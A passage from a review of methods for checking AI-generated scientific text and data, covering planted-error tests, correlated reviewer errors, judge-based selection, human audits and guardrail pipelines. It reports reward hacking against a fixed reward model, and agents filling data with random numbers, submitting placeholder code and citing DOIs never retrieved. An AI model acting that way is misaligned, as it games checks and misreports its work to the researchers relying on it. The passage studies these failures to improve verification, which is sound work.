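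Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found similar detection rates in psychology after planting 100 errors in ten papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them at $0.30 a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial service, found 57 at about $50 a paper, though it caught some that the other systems missed. Litvak did not measure false complaints. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and at three minutes per comment, a reader would need about two and a half hours per paper to check them.

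Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and some aren't errors at all. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best system recovered 71.6% of planted errors, but a manual audit of 40 planted errors found that only 33 were clearly valid. SPOT avoids this problem by using natural errors, but somebody had already noticed those, and errors nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

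Reviewer models may also handle figures poorly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports a test of two weaker models on 145 errors. The models found fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text, and neither noticed any reversed trends. Explicitly telling one of them to verify the paper raised its detection rate from 14–18% to 25%.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

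If one reviewer misses 20% of errors, adding a second that also misses 20% seems to leave only 4%. That holds if their misses are independent, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. For the general case, let m be the share each reviewer misses and B the share both miss. The correlation between their misses is

$$\varphi = \frac{B - m^2}{m(1-m)}$$

The numerator is the excess of joint misses over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability m. Solving for B with m = 0.2 and φ = 0.5 gives

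$$B = m^2 + \varphi\,m(1-m) = 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$$

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and together they miss 12%, they miss three times as many as the 4% expected if they were independent. The second reviewer misses 60% of the errors that got past the first (0.12/0.20).

Two models can tend to miss the same errors even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are hard for any reader to catch. If both receive only the blood-pressure group's table, neither can detect that trial 137's standard deviation is really a standard error. A model that also receives the trial report might detect it.

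In Litvak's results, seven of the 100 errors got past all 11 systems in the ranking. If the systems had missed errors independently, their individual detection rates imply that only about one error in 6,500 would have done so. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Pooling the systems still helped considerably, raising the number of errors detected from 71 for the best system to 93 for all 11 together.

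Zubeldia and colleagues measured the correlation on the astrophysics papers. It ranged from 0.2 to 0.54 across pairs of six reviewers or groups of reviewers. For Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions, it was 0.27. By the same formula, adjusted for their unequal miss rates, both would miss about 17% of the errors, compared with 11% if their misses were independent and 29% for Skepthical alone.

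Models from different developers also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that was equivalent to about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, a standard formula for the effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)φ), implies a correlation φ of about 0.44.

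A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average. Law questions differ from scientific manuscripts, but shared errors can mislead a vote on either.

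To find models that fail differently, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended questions. They measured the similarity of two models by how much better a compression program could shorten their answers together than separately, correcting for the mix of characters each model used. They then measured how often pairs gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, corrected for chance. This shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. When pairs were instead compared by the meanings of their answers, shared failure hardly differed between similar and dissimilar pairs. Choosing models that were dissimilar by the compression measure thus reduced shared errors by about half but did not eliminate them.

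Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than using a model from a different developer. Skepthical has to retrieve cited papers, while Claude Code could have retrieved them but never did. The correlation between which citation errors the two caught was only about 0.04. Skepthical missed 24 of the 45 errors and Claude Code missed 33, but both missed only about 18 of the same ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, since Skepthical also uses models from other developers, but it suggests that software should force retrieval rather than leave the choice to the model.

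Retrieval mattered less in machine learning, where the models had apparently learned more of the literature. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 58% of the citation errors without opening the cited papers, and Skepthical found 53%.

The evidence on tools is weaker. With detailed instructions, Claude Code wrote Python scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79% for a single call to the same model. Its correlation with Skepthical on these errors was also about 0.04, but both systems ran code. Claude Code missed only four errors and Skepthical only nine, and the correlation corresponds to a single shared miss, so it could easily be chance.

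### Selecting the draft that a judge prefers

A weak judge can still improve results when a group keeps the highest-scoring of many drafts. As described earlier, if true quality G and the judge's score P are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the gain is ρ times what a perfect judge would deliver. Reddy M and Karmakar prove this by writing the quality of a draft as

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

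where Z is the part of quality that the judge cannot detect. Choosing the highest P reveals nothing about Z, so Z averages zero in the chosen draft and the expected quality is ρ times the highest P. The best of 4,096 drafts is on average about 3.6 standard deviations better than a typical one. In their simulation, a judge with ρ = 0.5 gained 50.2% of that.

The result assumes that the drafts are independent draws from the same distribution and that the judge is equally reliable among excellent and poor drafts. The last assumption follows from the normal model but often fails in practice. In a larger test on small programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of the possible gain at N = 4,096, because it gave its highest scores to programs with misleading surface features. On real coding problems, language models with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 74% at N = 32, because they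 ranked the best candidates well. A calculation based on ranks predicted the gain much better, with a median error of about 4%.

Selecting drafts by a judge's score can mislead even if no model tries to deceive the judge. When Reddy M and Karmakar instructed a model to win over a judge, the model's scores did not rise. But picking the highest-scoring drafts from ordinary attempts still turned up some that the judge had scored far above their true quality.

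Training against a judge can be worse than selecting with it, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge overrates, while selection only chooses among drafts the model already produces. A correlation between the judge's scores and real quality measured before training may no longer hold afterward. In one training run, the score from a fixed reward model rose while the real score, from running the code, fell by 90%. When the reward model was updated with real results for 10% of the outputs, the real score was six times as high as with the fixed model. Updates based on a language model's verdicts worked less well.

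Sci-PRM's gains show that training on a learned score can work, but Zhao and colleagues could check those gains against known answers. A group that has a model revise a draft until the reviewer stops objecting is also optimising against that reviewer, so the final approval is weaker evidence than approval on the first review would have been.

### A reason to look

An unreliable reviewer can still be useful if authors treat its comments as places to check. Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines for STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey of 857 authors, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML reported that PAT had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. Jayaram and colleagues note that referees at STOC rarely check proofs in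 full, so many of these errors would probably have gone unnoticed.

The authors who answered may have been more enthusiastic than the rest, and nobody independently confirmed the errors they reported. Even so, only 55.8% at STOC said that the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, though 92.7% found it mostly or very helpful. Partly wrong feedback can still help because authors who know their own proof can often dismiss a wrong comment quickly, and a correct one may save a theorem.

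A specific objection is more useful than a review with no objections because an author can check it, whatever the reviewer's overall accuracy. A clean review leaves nothing to check and may have missed errors, since even GPT-5.5 missed 29 of Litvak's 100 errors.

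## Human review and audits

When a checker flags an item, a person usually has to decide whether the flag is right. Experts can also review a random sample of the items that no checker flagged. Nearly everything in such a sample will be correct, but reviewers can't tell how many errors the checker misses from the flagged items alone.

In the table of 200 trials, the checker flagged 270 of the 2,000 cells, and the group found on review that 80 of those were wrong. The group would have found the same whether the other 1,730 cells contained 20 errors (a residual error rate of 1.2%) or 400 (23%). A random sample of 300 unflagged cells would distinguish the two cases, because it would contain three or four errors in the first and about 70 in the second.

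Suppose the group finds three errors in that sample, or 1%. This suggests about 17 missed errors among the 1,730 cells and a detection rate of 80/97, or 82%. Because three is a small count, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to about 50 missed errors, so the detection rate could be between about 60% and 95%.

### Filtering candidates for experts

Sometimes experts read the items that pass instead of the ones that fail. This happens when models generate many candidate solutions to a hard problem and most of them are wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study this case. Rejecting a valid solution may lose a discovery, while passing an invalid one only takes up an expert's time. They therefore cap the false positive rate f, here the share of valid solutions rejected, and try to make the detection rate d, the share of invalid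 solutions rejected, as high as possible. If a share p of the candidates is valid, the number an expert reads for each valid one that gets through is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

Their method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. A model splits the solution in two and then splits each half again. It lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each piece. A validator model then reads the problem, the full solution and one proposed error at a time, and classifies the error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times per error, and the error's score is the share of "serious" verdicts. The solution's score is its highest error score, and the software rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

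Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of mathematics problems with known solutions, which they withheld from the models. They used no proof checker and chose weaker models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking them. For comparison, the same model judged each whole solution 16 times and rejected it if enough votes went against it. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

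| Problem set | Valid and invalid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (student competition) | 50 and 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competitions) | 37 and 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35 and 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify would leave experts 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting, and the trained validator would leave 57% fewer. With GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-OSS-120B, the published figures imply a reduction of about 35% without training. If only 2% of candidates were valid, the Putnam100 results imply that experts would read about 33 candidates per valid solution with voting, 16 with OSVerify and 6 with the trained validator.

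Nie and colleagues measured these savings in solutions and did not time any reviewers. The invalid solutions that survive the filter probably take the longest to refute. The researchers also chose each threshold on the same solutions they then scored, which makes every method look better. In a fairer test on Putnam100, they set the threshold on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones, while voting could meet the 5% target only by passing every solution.

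The trained validator's result on Putnam100 needs some caution. The valid solutions there are official ones, and the invalid ones come from models, so a validator could partly tell them apart by style. Training helped much less on FirstProof-Eval and not at all on Hard2Verify, where models wrote every solution. (Hard2Verify also left less room for improvement.)

When reviewers read only the solutions that pass a filter, an audit has to sample the rejected ones. But if the filter wrongly rejects one of 20 valid solutions among 1,000 candidates, a sample of 300 from the roughly 700 rejected would probably miss it. Running the filter on solutions already known to be valid is an easier way to measure how many valid solutions it rejects.

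### Whether people notice the errors

An expert who reviews an incorrect item may still miss the error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant does not necessarily help them find errors. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with little oversight. The teams tried to reproduce published social science results and looked for coding errors. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and found fewer major errors. In the working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research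 Reproducibility* (2025), human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either other group, and AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. The models have improved since, and the teams were checking published research rather than model output.

Some people do not check model output at all. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts compared a question-answering system's statements with the relevant papers, but only one in ten deliberately checked its citations. The others found wrong citations by chance. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues surveyed 63 people who had briefly used a literature review system with mandatory human approval steps. Twenty-two of them (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. These answers are self-reported, and the survey did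 not measure how many errors people would catch.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) suggests that fluent text invites this trust because readers take fluency and confidence as signs of knowledge. These signs are fairly reliable among people, because someone who is often confidently wrong loses credibility. But developers train models on what readers prefer, so the models' text is fluent and confident even when it is wrong. This explanation is an argument rather than an experimental result, though it fits the survey.

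Human reviewers may supervise a model less well as its errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring, which found that people are more likely to miss a signal when signals are rarer and as they monitor for longer. They also check a system less as it fails less often.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a warning system, which researchers call disuse. If a checker flags 80% of errors but reviewers, tired of false alarms, dismiss 40% of the correct flags, they correct only 48% of the errors. Most of the remaining 52% were flagged and dismissed.

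A checker's false assurances may do more harm than its false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examined language models that audit code using another program's reports. The models tended to investigate false alarms and find them baseless, but they accepted false assurances that code was safe. The proposed explanation is that models stop looking after an assurance, whereas an alarm gives them a specific place to check. The test involved only models, but the paper notes similar behaviour in people who rely on automated aids. This is a good reason to give auditors a mix of flagged and unflagged items without showing them the checker's verdicts.

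How a group divides work among AI agents, fixed code and people also matters. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of producing social science studies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, AI agents ran the whole process. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Experts found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs with AI agents alone and in 16 of 100 runs with fixed code and human approval. Another 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each helped.

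The 16% figure does not count some serious weaknesses, since 35% of the runs with human approval still had no credible method for establishing cause and effect. Zhu and colleagues also did not measure how carefully the approvers checked, so the study supports the arrangement as a whole but provides little evidence about how well people spot errors.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen items and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be

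$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If 1% of items contain errors, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing none. That chance is smaller at higher error rates, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 items can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of n items with no errors, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. Finding one error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to about 2.6%.

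The upper limit an audit can place on the error rate depends mainly on how many items the auditor checks, not on their share of the total. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking 25% of the output when a tool extracts data from papers it has retrieved, with the sample spread across different kinds of item. For a summary with 40 claims, that means checking ten. If a random ten are all correct, up to nine of the 40 (22.5%) could still be wrong at 95% confidence. For a table with 2,000 cells, it means checking 500, and if a random 500 are all correct, up to ten cells (0.5%) could be wrong at the same confidence level.

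This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor notices only 70% of them, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.4%. If the auditor notices a third, as reviewers did in the better peer review trials, the bound is 3%. Auditors should miss a smaller share of errors than those reviewers did, because comparing one cell with a trial report is easier than reviewing a manuscript.

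The group also has to sample items from the whole output. A misread trial report can make every value taken from it wrong, so the group learns less from checking 300 cells from 30 reports than from checking 300 cells spread over all 200. A sample from last year's model is weak evidence about its replacement.

### Correcting a checker's count

A checker can process every item but makes mistakes, while people are more reliable but can check only a sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Let f be 1 for an item the checker calls bad and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for people's verdicts. With N items in total and n in the random sample, the estimated share of bad items is

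$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose a checker flags 6% of 10,000 claims as bad. In a random sample of 500 of these claims, it flags 5%, but human reviewers find that 9% are bad. The checker undercounts by four percentage points in the sample, so the estimate for all the claims is 6% + 4%, or 10%.

The sample alone would give an estimate of 9%. The combined estimate is higher because the checker flagged a smaller share of claims in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly fewer bad claims than average.

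The checker's verdicts make the estimate more precise only if they match people's verdicts on the same claims often enough. In this sample, people found 45 bad claims and the checker flagged 25. If 20 of those flags were right, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the sample alone. If only ten were right, it is 1.4, and the group would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the checker. In either case, the method estimates how many claims are bad but doesn't identify which ones, and it assumes people's labels are correct.

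### When experts disagree or cannot know

Expert labels can be wrong too. Experts with PhD-level training in mathematics labelled the steps of the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, and 42 solutions were valid according to their labels. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and reclassified five of the 42 as invalid, including one that relied on a theorem that does not exist.

People also miss errors that models find. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of these, but also three that the evaluator had missed. An audit that took the evaluator's list as complete would have counted those three as false alarms. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), which tested data extraction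 for a review of 536 disease models, warns that treating human labels as perfect may overstate language models' errors.

Having two experts label the sample independently shows how much the result depends on who does the labeling. If both call six of 300 claims wrong, and only one objects to another nine, the error rate is 2% by the lenient standard and 5% by the strict one. A third expert can settle disagreements caused by slips, such as a misread unit. But if the experts disagree about what the evidence supports, a majority vote would hide that, so the group should report both rates.

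Sometimes no expert can decide whether a value is correct, for example because a trial report does not say whether a figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. If auditors find three errors in 300 cells and cannot decide another 12, the error rate is between 1% and 5%. Leaving out the 12 gives about 1%, but this assumes that they are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. They may well be, since unclear reports are hard for models too.

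### Planted errors and later outcomes

A group can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. If it hides 50 wrong values in a copy of a data table and reviewers find 35, their detection rate is 70%. If they also find 14 real errors, the original table probably contained about 20 real errors (14/0.7). Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help reviewers stay alert.

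The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If reviewers catch only 35% of the real errors, the table contained 40, not 20. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and making harder ones required deleting information from the papers instead of just inserting mistakes. Litvak also spread the errors evenly across categories, although nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. To correct for this, Litvak considers counting the errors that systems find in real papers and scaling up each category's count by how often the systems miss planted errors of that kind. This fails for any category that no system can detect.

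A planted error can be easy to spot if it conflicts with other records. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) planted faults that did not occur often enough on their own in AI-generated projects, such as letting test data into the training set. The logs were then changed to match the altered code.

Later experiments, replications and corrections confirm or refute some results without relying on one reviewer's opinion, but they cover a biased selection. For example, a laboratory that tests only the top-ranked drug targets learns nothing about the rest. Testing a few randomly chosen lower-ranked targets would help fill this gap, which also arises when reviewers check only flagged items. Surprising and widely cited results also attract more replication attempts than ordinary ones.

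A failed attempt to reproduce a result does not always refute it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 *Science* papers and could reproduce only 26% of them. If a paper's data are missing, nobody learns whether it was right. Outcomes also arrive late, often after the group has replaced the model that produced the result.

### Blueprints

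Ma proposes that authors publish a graph, called a blueprint, with each paper, which is meant to save reviewers from reconstructing the argument. The main nodes are claims, evidence and assumptions, and links show which nodes support or contradict others. Other nodes hold definitions, open questions and reviewers' objections. A "synthesis" node joins premises that support a claim only in combination.

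In a blueprint for the blood-pressure study, the pooled effect would be a claim. The table of trials would support it as evidence, along with the assumption that every value in one column is a standard deviation. One reviewer could check only that assumption against a few trial reports, while another examined a different link. A reviewer who found that the value for trial 137 was a standard error would attach an objection to the claim. The authors would have to answer the objection or change the claim's status from "supported" back to "stated".

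The idea comes from leanblueprint, a tool that mathematicians use to divide a long formal proof into small statements. It let many contributors, including non-experts, work on separate parts of a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Lean checks whether each part is proved, but no equivalent checker exists for a claim about blood pressure, so "supported" in Ma's blueprints records only the authors' opinion. Software can warn about structural faults, such as circular support or a "supported" claim with nothing supporting it, but it cannot assess the quality of the evidence.

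Ma acknowledges that authors can hide the difficult part of an argument in one large node, and that a model can generate a plausible graph as well as plausible prose. A blueprint can also omit assumptions. If the blood-pressure group never thought about standard errors, its blueprint would contain no assumption about them for a reviewer to check.

Ma has built a working prototype with an editor for people and commands for AI agents, and has tried it mainly with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ma has also made a blueprint of the paper that proposes the idea. The claim that blueprints save reviewers time is still a hypothesis. Ma suggests comparing papers with their blueprints on how long they take to check, how many errors reviewers find and how much reviewers agree, and measuring the extra work for authors.

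## Combining the layers, and what they cost

A system that produces scientific text or data can run many of these checks on the same output. How much they catch together depends on where each check runs and what information it receives. Most of the cost comes from human review of what the software flags.

### From request to release

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) organises a system around four decisions: whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. Suppose someone in the blood-pressure group asks for a summary of how the drug works in kidney patients, with a pooled estimate. A full system could handle the request in seven steps.

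1. Software screens the request, for example for patient names or for pasted text that contains hidden instructions to the model.
2. The model gets a short list of tools. It can search the literature and run the group's tested scripts, but it cannot edit the table of trials.
3. The software retrieves passages and drops retracted papers. If it finds too little, it stops and reports that.
4. After each calculation, fixed rules test the units, the ranges and the number of trials before the next step starts.
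5. When the draft is finished, software looks up every reference, compares each claim with its source and recalculates the pooled estimate.
6. A person reviews the flagged claims and a random sample of the others.
7. The system saves a provenance record, which is a log of the sources, data, code, model versions and decisions behind the summary.

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary's system, SafeShield, handles the third step differently. If it finds too little evidence, its model answers without any, which is a poor rule for scientific work.

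They also tested how much the connections between checks matter by cutting a connection and leaving the checks in place. The release check normally receives the passages that the model used for its answer. On 200 questions, it made the right decision 96.0% of the time with the passages and 69.5% without them, and the share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. The answers it released were about as faithful to their sources as before, so the main damage was that it blocked good answers. In another test, the input check still recorded its rejections but no longer stopped the requests, and the share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. Both tests used general material and a model with only four billion parameters, so the percentages may differ for scientific work.

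### What general-purpose products leave out

Companies offer guardrails for chatbots and business software. *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science* (Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) was an early account of what these guardrails lack for research. It reproduces a comparison of six products, including Llama Guard, which sorts text into categories of harm, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which keeps a conversation within set limits. All six screened for toxic text, and nearly all addressed invented content. Only one covered privacy, and none covered robustness against manipulated input. The products have changed since, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

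Even a perfect version of such a product would probably pass the standard error that the model entered for trial 137, because the value is inoffensive, relevant and of the correct data type.

Pantha and colleagues group the needs of science under trustworthiness, ethics and bias, safety, and law, and grade each need by how much work existing guardrails require. Privacy and harmful content need little work. Attribution (crediting the right source) needs considerable refinement. They found almost nothing usable for time sensitivity, intellectual property, or what they call knowledge contextualisation, which means fitting a finding to the conditions where someone wants to apply it. Farming advice for a temperate region, for example, can ruin crops in a dry one. Knowledge contextualisation also covers conflicts between studies. They also point out that bias in science often has little to do with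 gender or race. A model may favour positive results, or repeat a dominant hypothesis more often than the evidence justifies.

Attribution has progressed most since then, through the reference and claim checkers described earlier. Retrieval and retraction lookups partly address time sensitivity. FactReasoner can weigh passages that contradict each other. Fitting findings to their context has advanced least, and the most concrete proposals for it come from Earth science.

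General products are still useful for screening inputs, but catching more harmful prompts can mean refusing more harmless ones. On 400 general prompts, half of them harmful, NeMo Guardrails blocked 52% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, while SafeShield blocked 88% of the harmful prompts and 10.5% of the harmless ones. A toxicology group would probably see more false refusals than that, since its ordinary questions mention poisons.

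### What exists at NASA and in Earth science

NASA's agent project offers guardrails as separate components, which teams choose when they design an agent and keep active while it runs. As NASA IMPACT describes them, Granite Guardian is a ready-made model that screens for harmful content, bias and attempts to bypass the rules. It also checks whether an answer is relevant and supported by the retrieved passages. FactReasoner scores the answer's individual claims. The Risk Agent model classifies and explains risks in an output, using a general risk list from IBM and a NASA list for scientific literature. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes an open-source library, Risk Atlas Nexus, that combines the IBM list with others, including one from MIT.

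NASA's project also has a rule, called defence in depth, for placing these components. Teams put filters at the input, checks at intermediate steps and verification at the output, and repeat this wherever one agent hands work to another. NASA IMPACT reports no results for the components together, so it is unclear how many errors they catch or how many good outputs they flag.

*Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) describes how a team designed one NASA agent that helps people find Earth science data. Before writing any prompts, the designers recorded which actions the agent must never take, what it must never guess and when it must call in a person. This order makes sense because a rule such as "never guess a missing unit" affects the choice of tools and tests as well as the wording of the prompt.

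The seven-layer stack that Kuznetsov and colleagues propose for Earth science is still a design. The two lowest layers concern data, the next three tools, and the top two validation and trust. An agent sends requests down through the layers and gets back results it can check. People then review the results before release, with more scrutiny where the risk is higher. Many parts already exist, such as the archives and analysis libraries, but as of August 2026 Kuznetsov and colleagues knew of no standard, institutionally run interface through which agents could use the shared climate archives.

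The most unusual idea is in the data layers, where each data set would come with rules that software can read. The rules for a set of ocean temperatures might require cell areas for any average, and might allow comparison with observations only as a distribution, never year by year. A checker could then stop an invalid comparison without having any climate science built into it. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest testing this by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without the rules, then counting the agent's silent errors and the guardrails' false alarms.

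*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes an agent with several of these layers. The agent analyses CMIP6, a large archive of climate simulations, and can search 6,581 papers. Software inspects the agent's code before it runs and blocks image-processing filters on map data, because these measure change per grid cell instead of per kilometre. The software also raises a critical alarm if the code fills a variable named after a climate model with random numbers, which agents had done when a download failed. After each run, the software prints the minimum, mean and maximum of the results and passes them to two reviewer models from different developers.

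In one analysis, the agent ranked climate models by how closely the changing strength of their El Niño cycles followed the observed record over time. A reviewer objected because these simulations do not start from observed conditions, so even a good one will have strong and weak periods at different times from the real ocean. The agent then compared distributions instead, and a different set of models ranked highest.

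Pantiukhin and colleagues also report failures in the reviews. The agent sometimes gave in to a reviewer and made its work worse, left requests for revision unresolved, or submitted placeholder code. To guard against bad advice, they instruct the agent to reject any criticism that contradicts the printed statistics. This could also make it reject valid criticism, because a wrong analysis can produce plausible statistics. They demonstrate the system on seven analyses but have not measured its retrieval in a controlled test, because nobody has yet labelled which papers answer which questions.

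### Errors add up over steps

If an analysis has 20 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all 20 steps are right in 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). If a check after each step catches 80% of that step's errors and someone corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and 92% of runs are free of errors (0.996²⁰).

A single check at the end that caught 80% of the faulty runs would do about as well, leaving 93% of runs correct. But a final check that good is hard to build. In the river-basin analysis described earlier, the missing land fraction changed the final figures by only a few per cent, whereas a rule that inspected the averaging step could have looked for the weights directly. Catching a fault at step 4 also means redoing one step instead of 20.

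Checks between steps need a very low false positive rate, because a long run gives them many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 20 checks wrongly flags an error 5% of the time, 64% of faultless runs will be interrupted at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 2% will be. This favours fixed rules over a model's judgement.

The check also has to test the science, not just whether the program runs. In the river-basin test from *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026), six models attempted seven tasks four times each. The models wrote their own code in one condition and could only combine 24 validated tools in the other. Whenever a run crashed, the researchers gave the model the error message and let it try again, up to three times.

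| Result of 168 runs | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repair | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Plausible but wrong | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obviously wrong | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crashed | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

The models repaired 61 crashes in their own code, but only six of those runs became correct and 39 became plausible but wrong. Among all the outputs that looked right, the share that were right fell from 25% (9 of 36) before the repairs to 19% (15 of 81) afterwards. An error message shows why a program stopped, so the model fixes that and leaves the faulty method in place. The three strongest models produced 26 of the 39 new silent errors.

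The grading favoured the tools somewhat. A run counted as correct only if its numbers matched those from the researchers' hand-built workflow, so a script that used a different but defensible method would have been marked wrong. Better instructions might also have helped the models that wrote code. Neither point seems likely to explain a gap as wide as 143 to 15.

Limiting the tools does not prevent every mistake. In all four runs of the water-balance task, one small model, o4-mini, read "1985–1989" as two years instead of five, so the tools worked correctly on the wrong years. Repeating the run would not have exposed this error. Comparing models would not have exposed some errors in the free code either. In one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths out the extremes.

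### The provenance record

When someone finds an error after release, a provenance record shows which step caused it and which other results it affected. The record needs to include the version of every data set, tool and model, the inputs to each step, the verdict of each check and the name of anyone who approved the result. A log of rejections alone would not show why a bad answer got through. SafeShield also logs the checks that an answer passed, with the rule and evidence behind each decision.

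Language models can give different outputs even with the same settings, so rerunning the conversation may not reproduce a result. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend saving the code, software environment and data versions instead, so anyone can repeat the calculation within a stated tolerance. In the tool-based system of Zhou, Qian and Leung, the software saves the list of steps with the code version and the time, and anyone with the tool library can rerun those steps without a language model.

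Records help reviewers as well. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* in which a model looked for planted faults in the methods of AI-generated research. It was right 55% of the time when it had only the paper and 82% when it also had the logs and code.

A record can also support a simple check on citations. In one session that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited, seven of 21 cited DOIs had never appeared in any search result the agent received. Software can find these by comparing the cited DOIs with those in the recorded search results, without consulting an outside database.

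But the record must distinguish an empty result from a failed search. In another incident, a software update broke the literature search. Every affected session reported that it had found no relevant documents and then answered without any. Nobody noticed until a later log review found 28 identical errors.

A change can do harm even when it is recorded. When an agent could not obtain data from a high-resolution climate model, it used another version of the model and logged the substitution. The log was accurate, but the set of models no longer matched its description. A rule listing the permitted substitutions in advance would have either stopped the run or openly allowed the substitution.

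### A budget for 1,000 claims

Suppose the blood-pressure group has 1,000 claims to check, 10% of them wrong, and a person needs five minutes to review each flagged claim. The group can choose between a lenient and a strict checker, with the rates that Goo and colleagues measured for AttrScore and GPT-4o on SciFact claims.

| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.54 | 0.92 |
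| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 54 | 92 |
| Right claims flagged | 90 | 486 |
| All flags | 144 | 578 |
| Review time | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Wrong claims missed | 46 | 8 |

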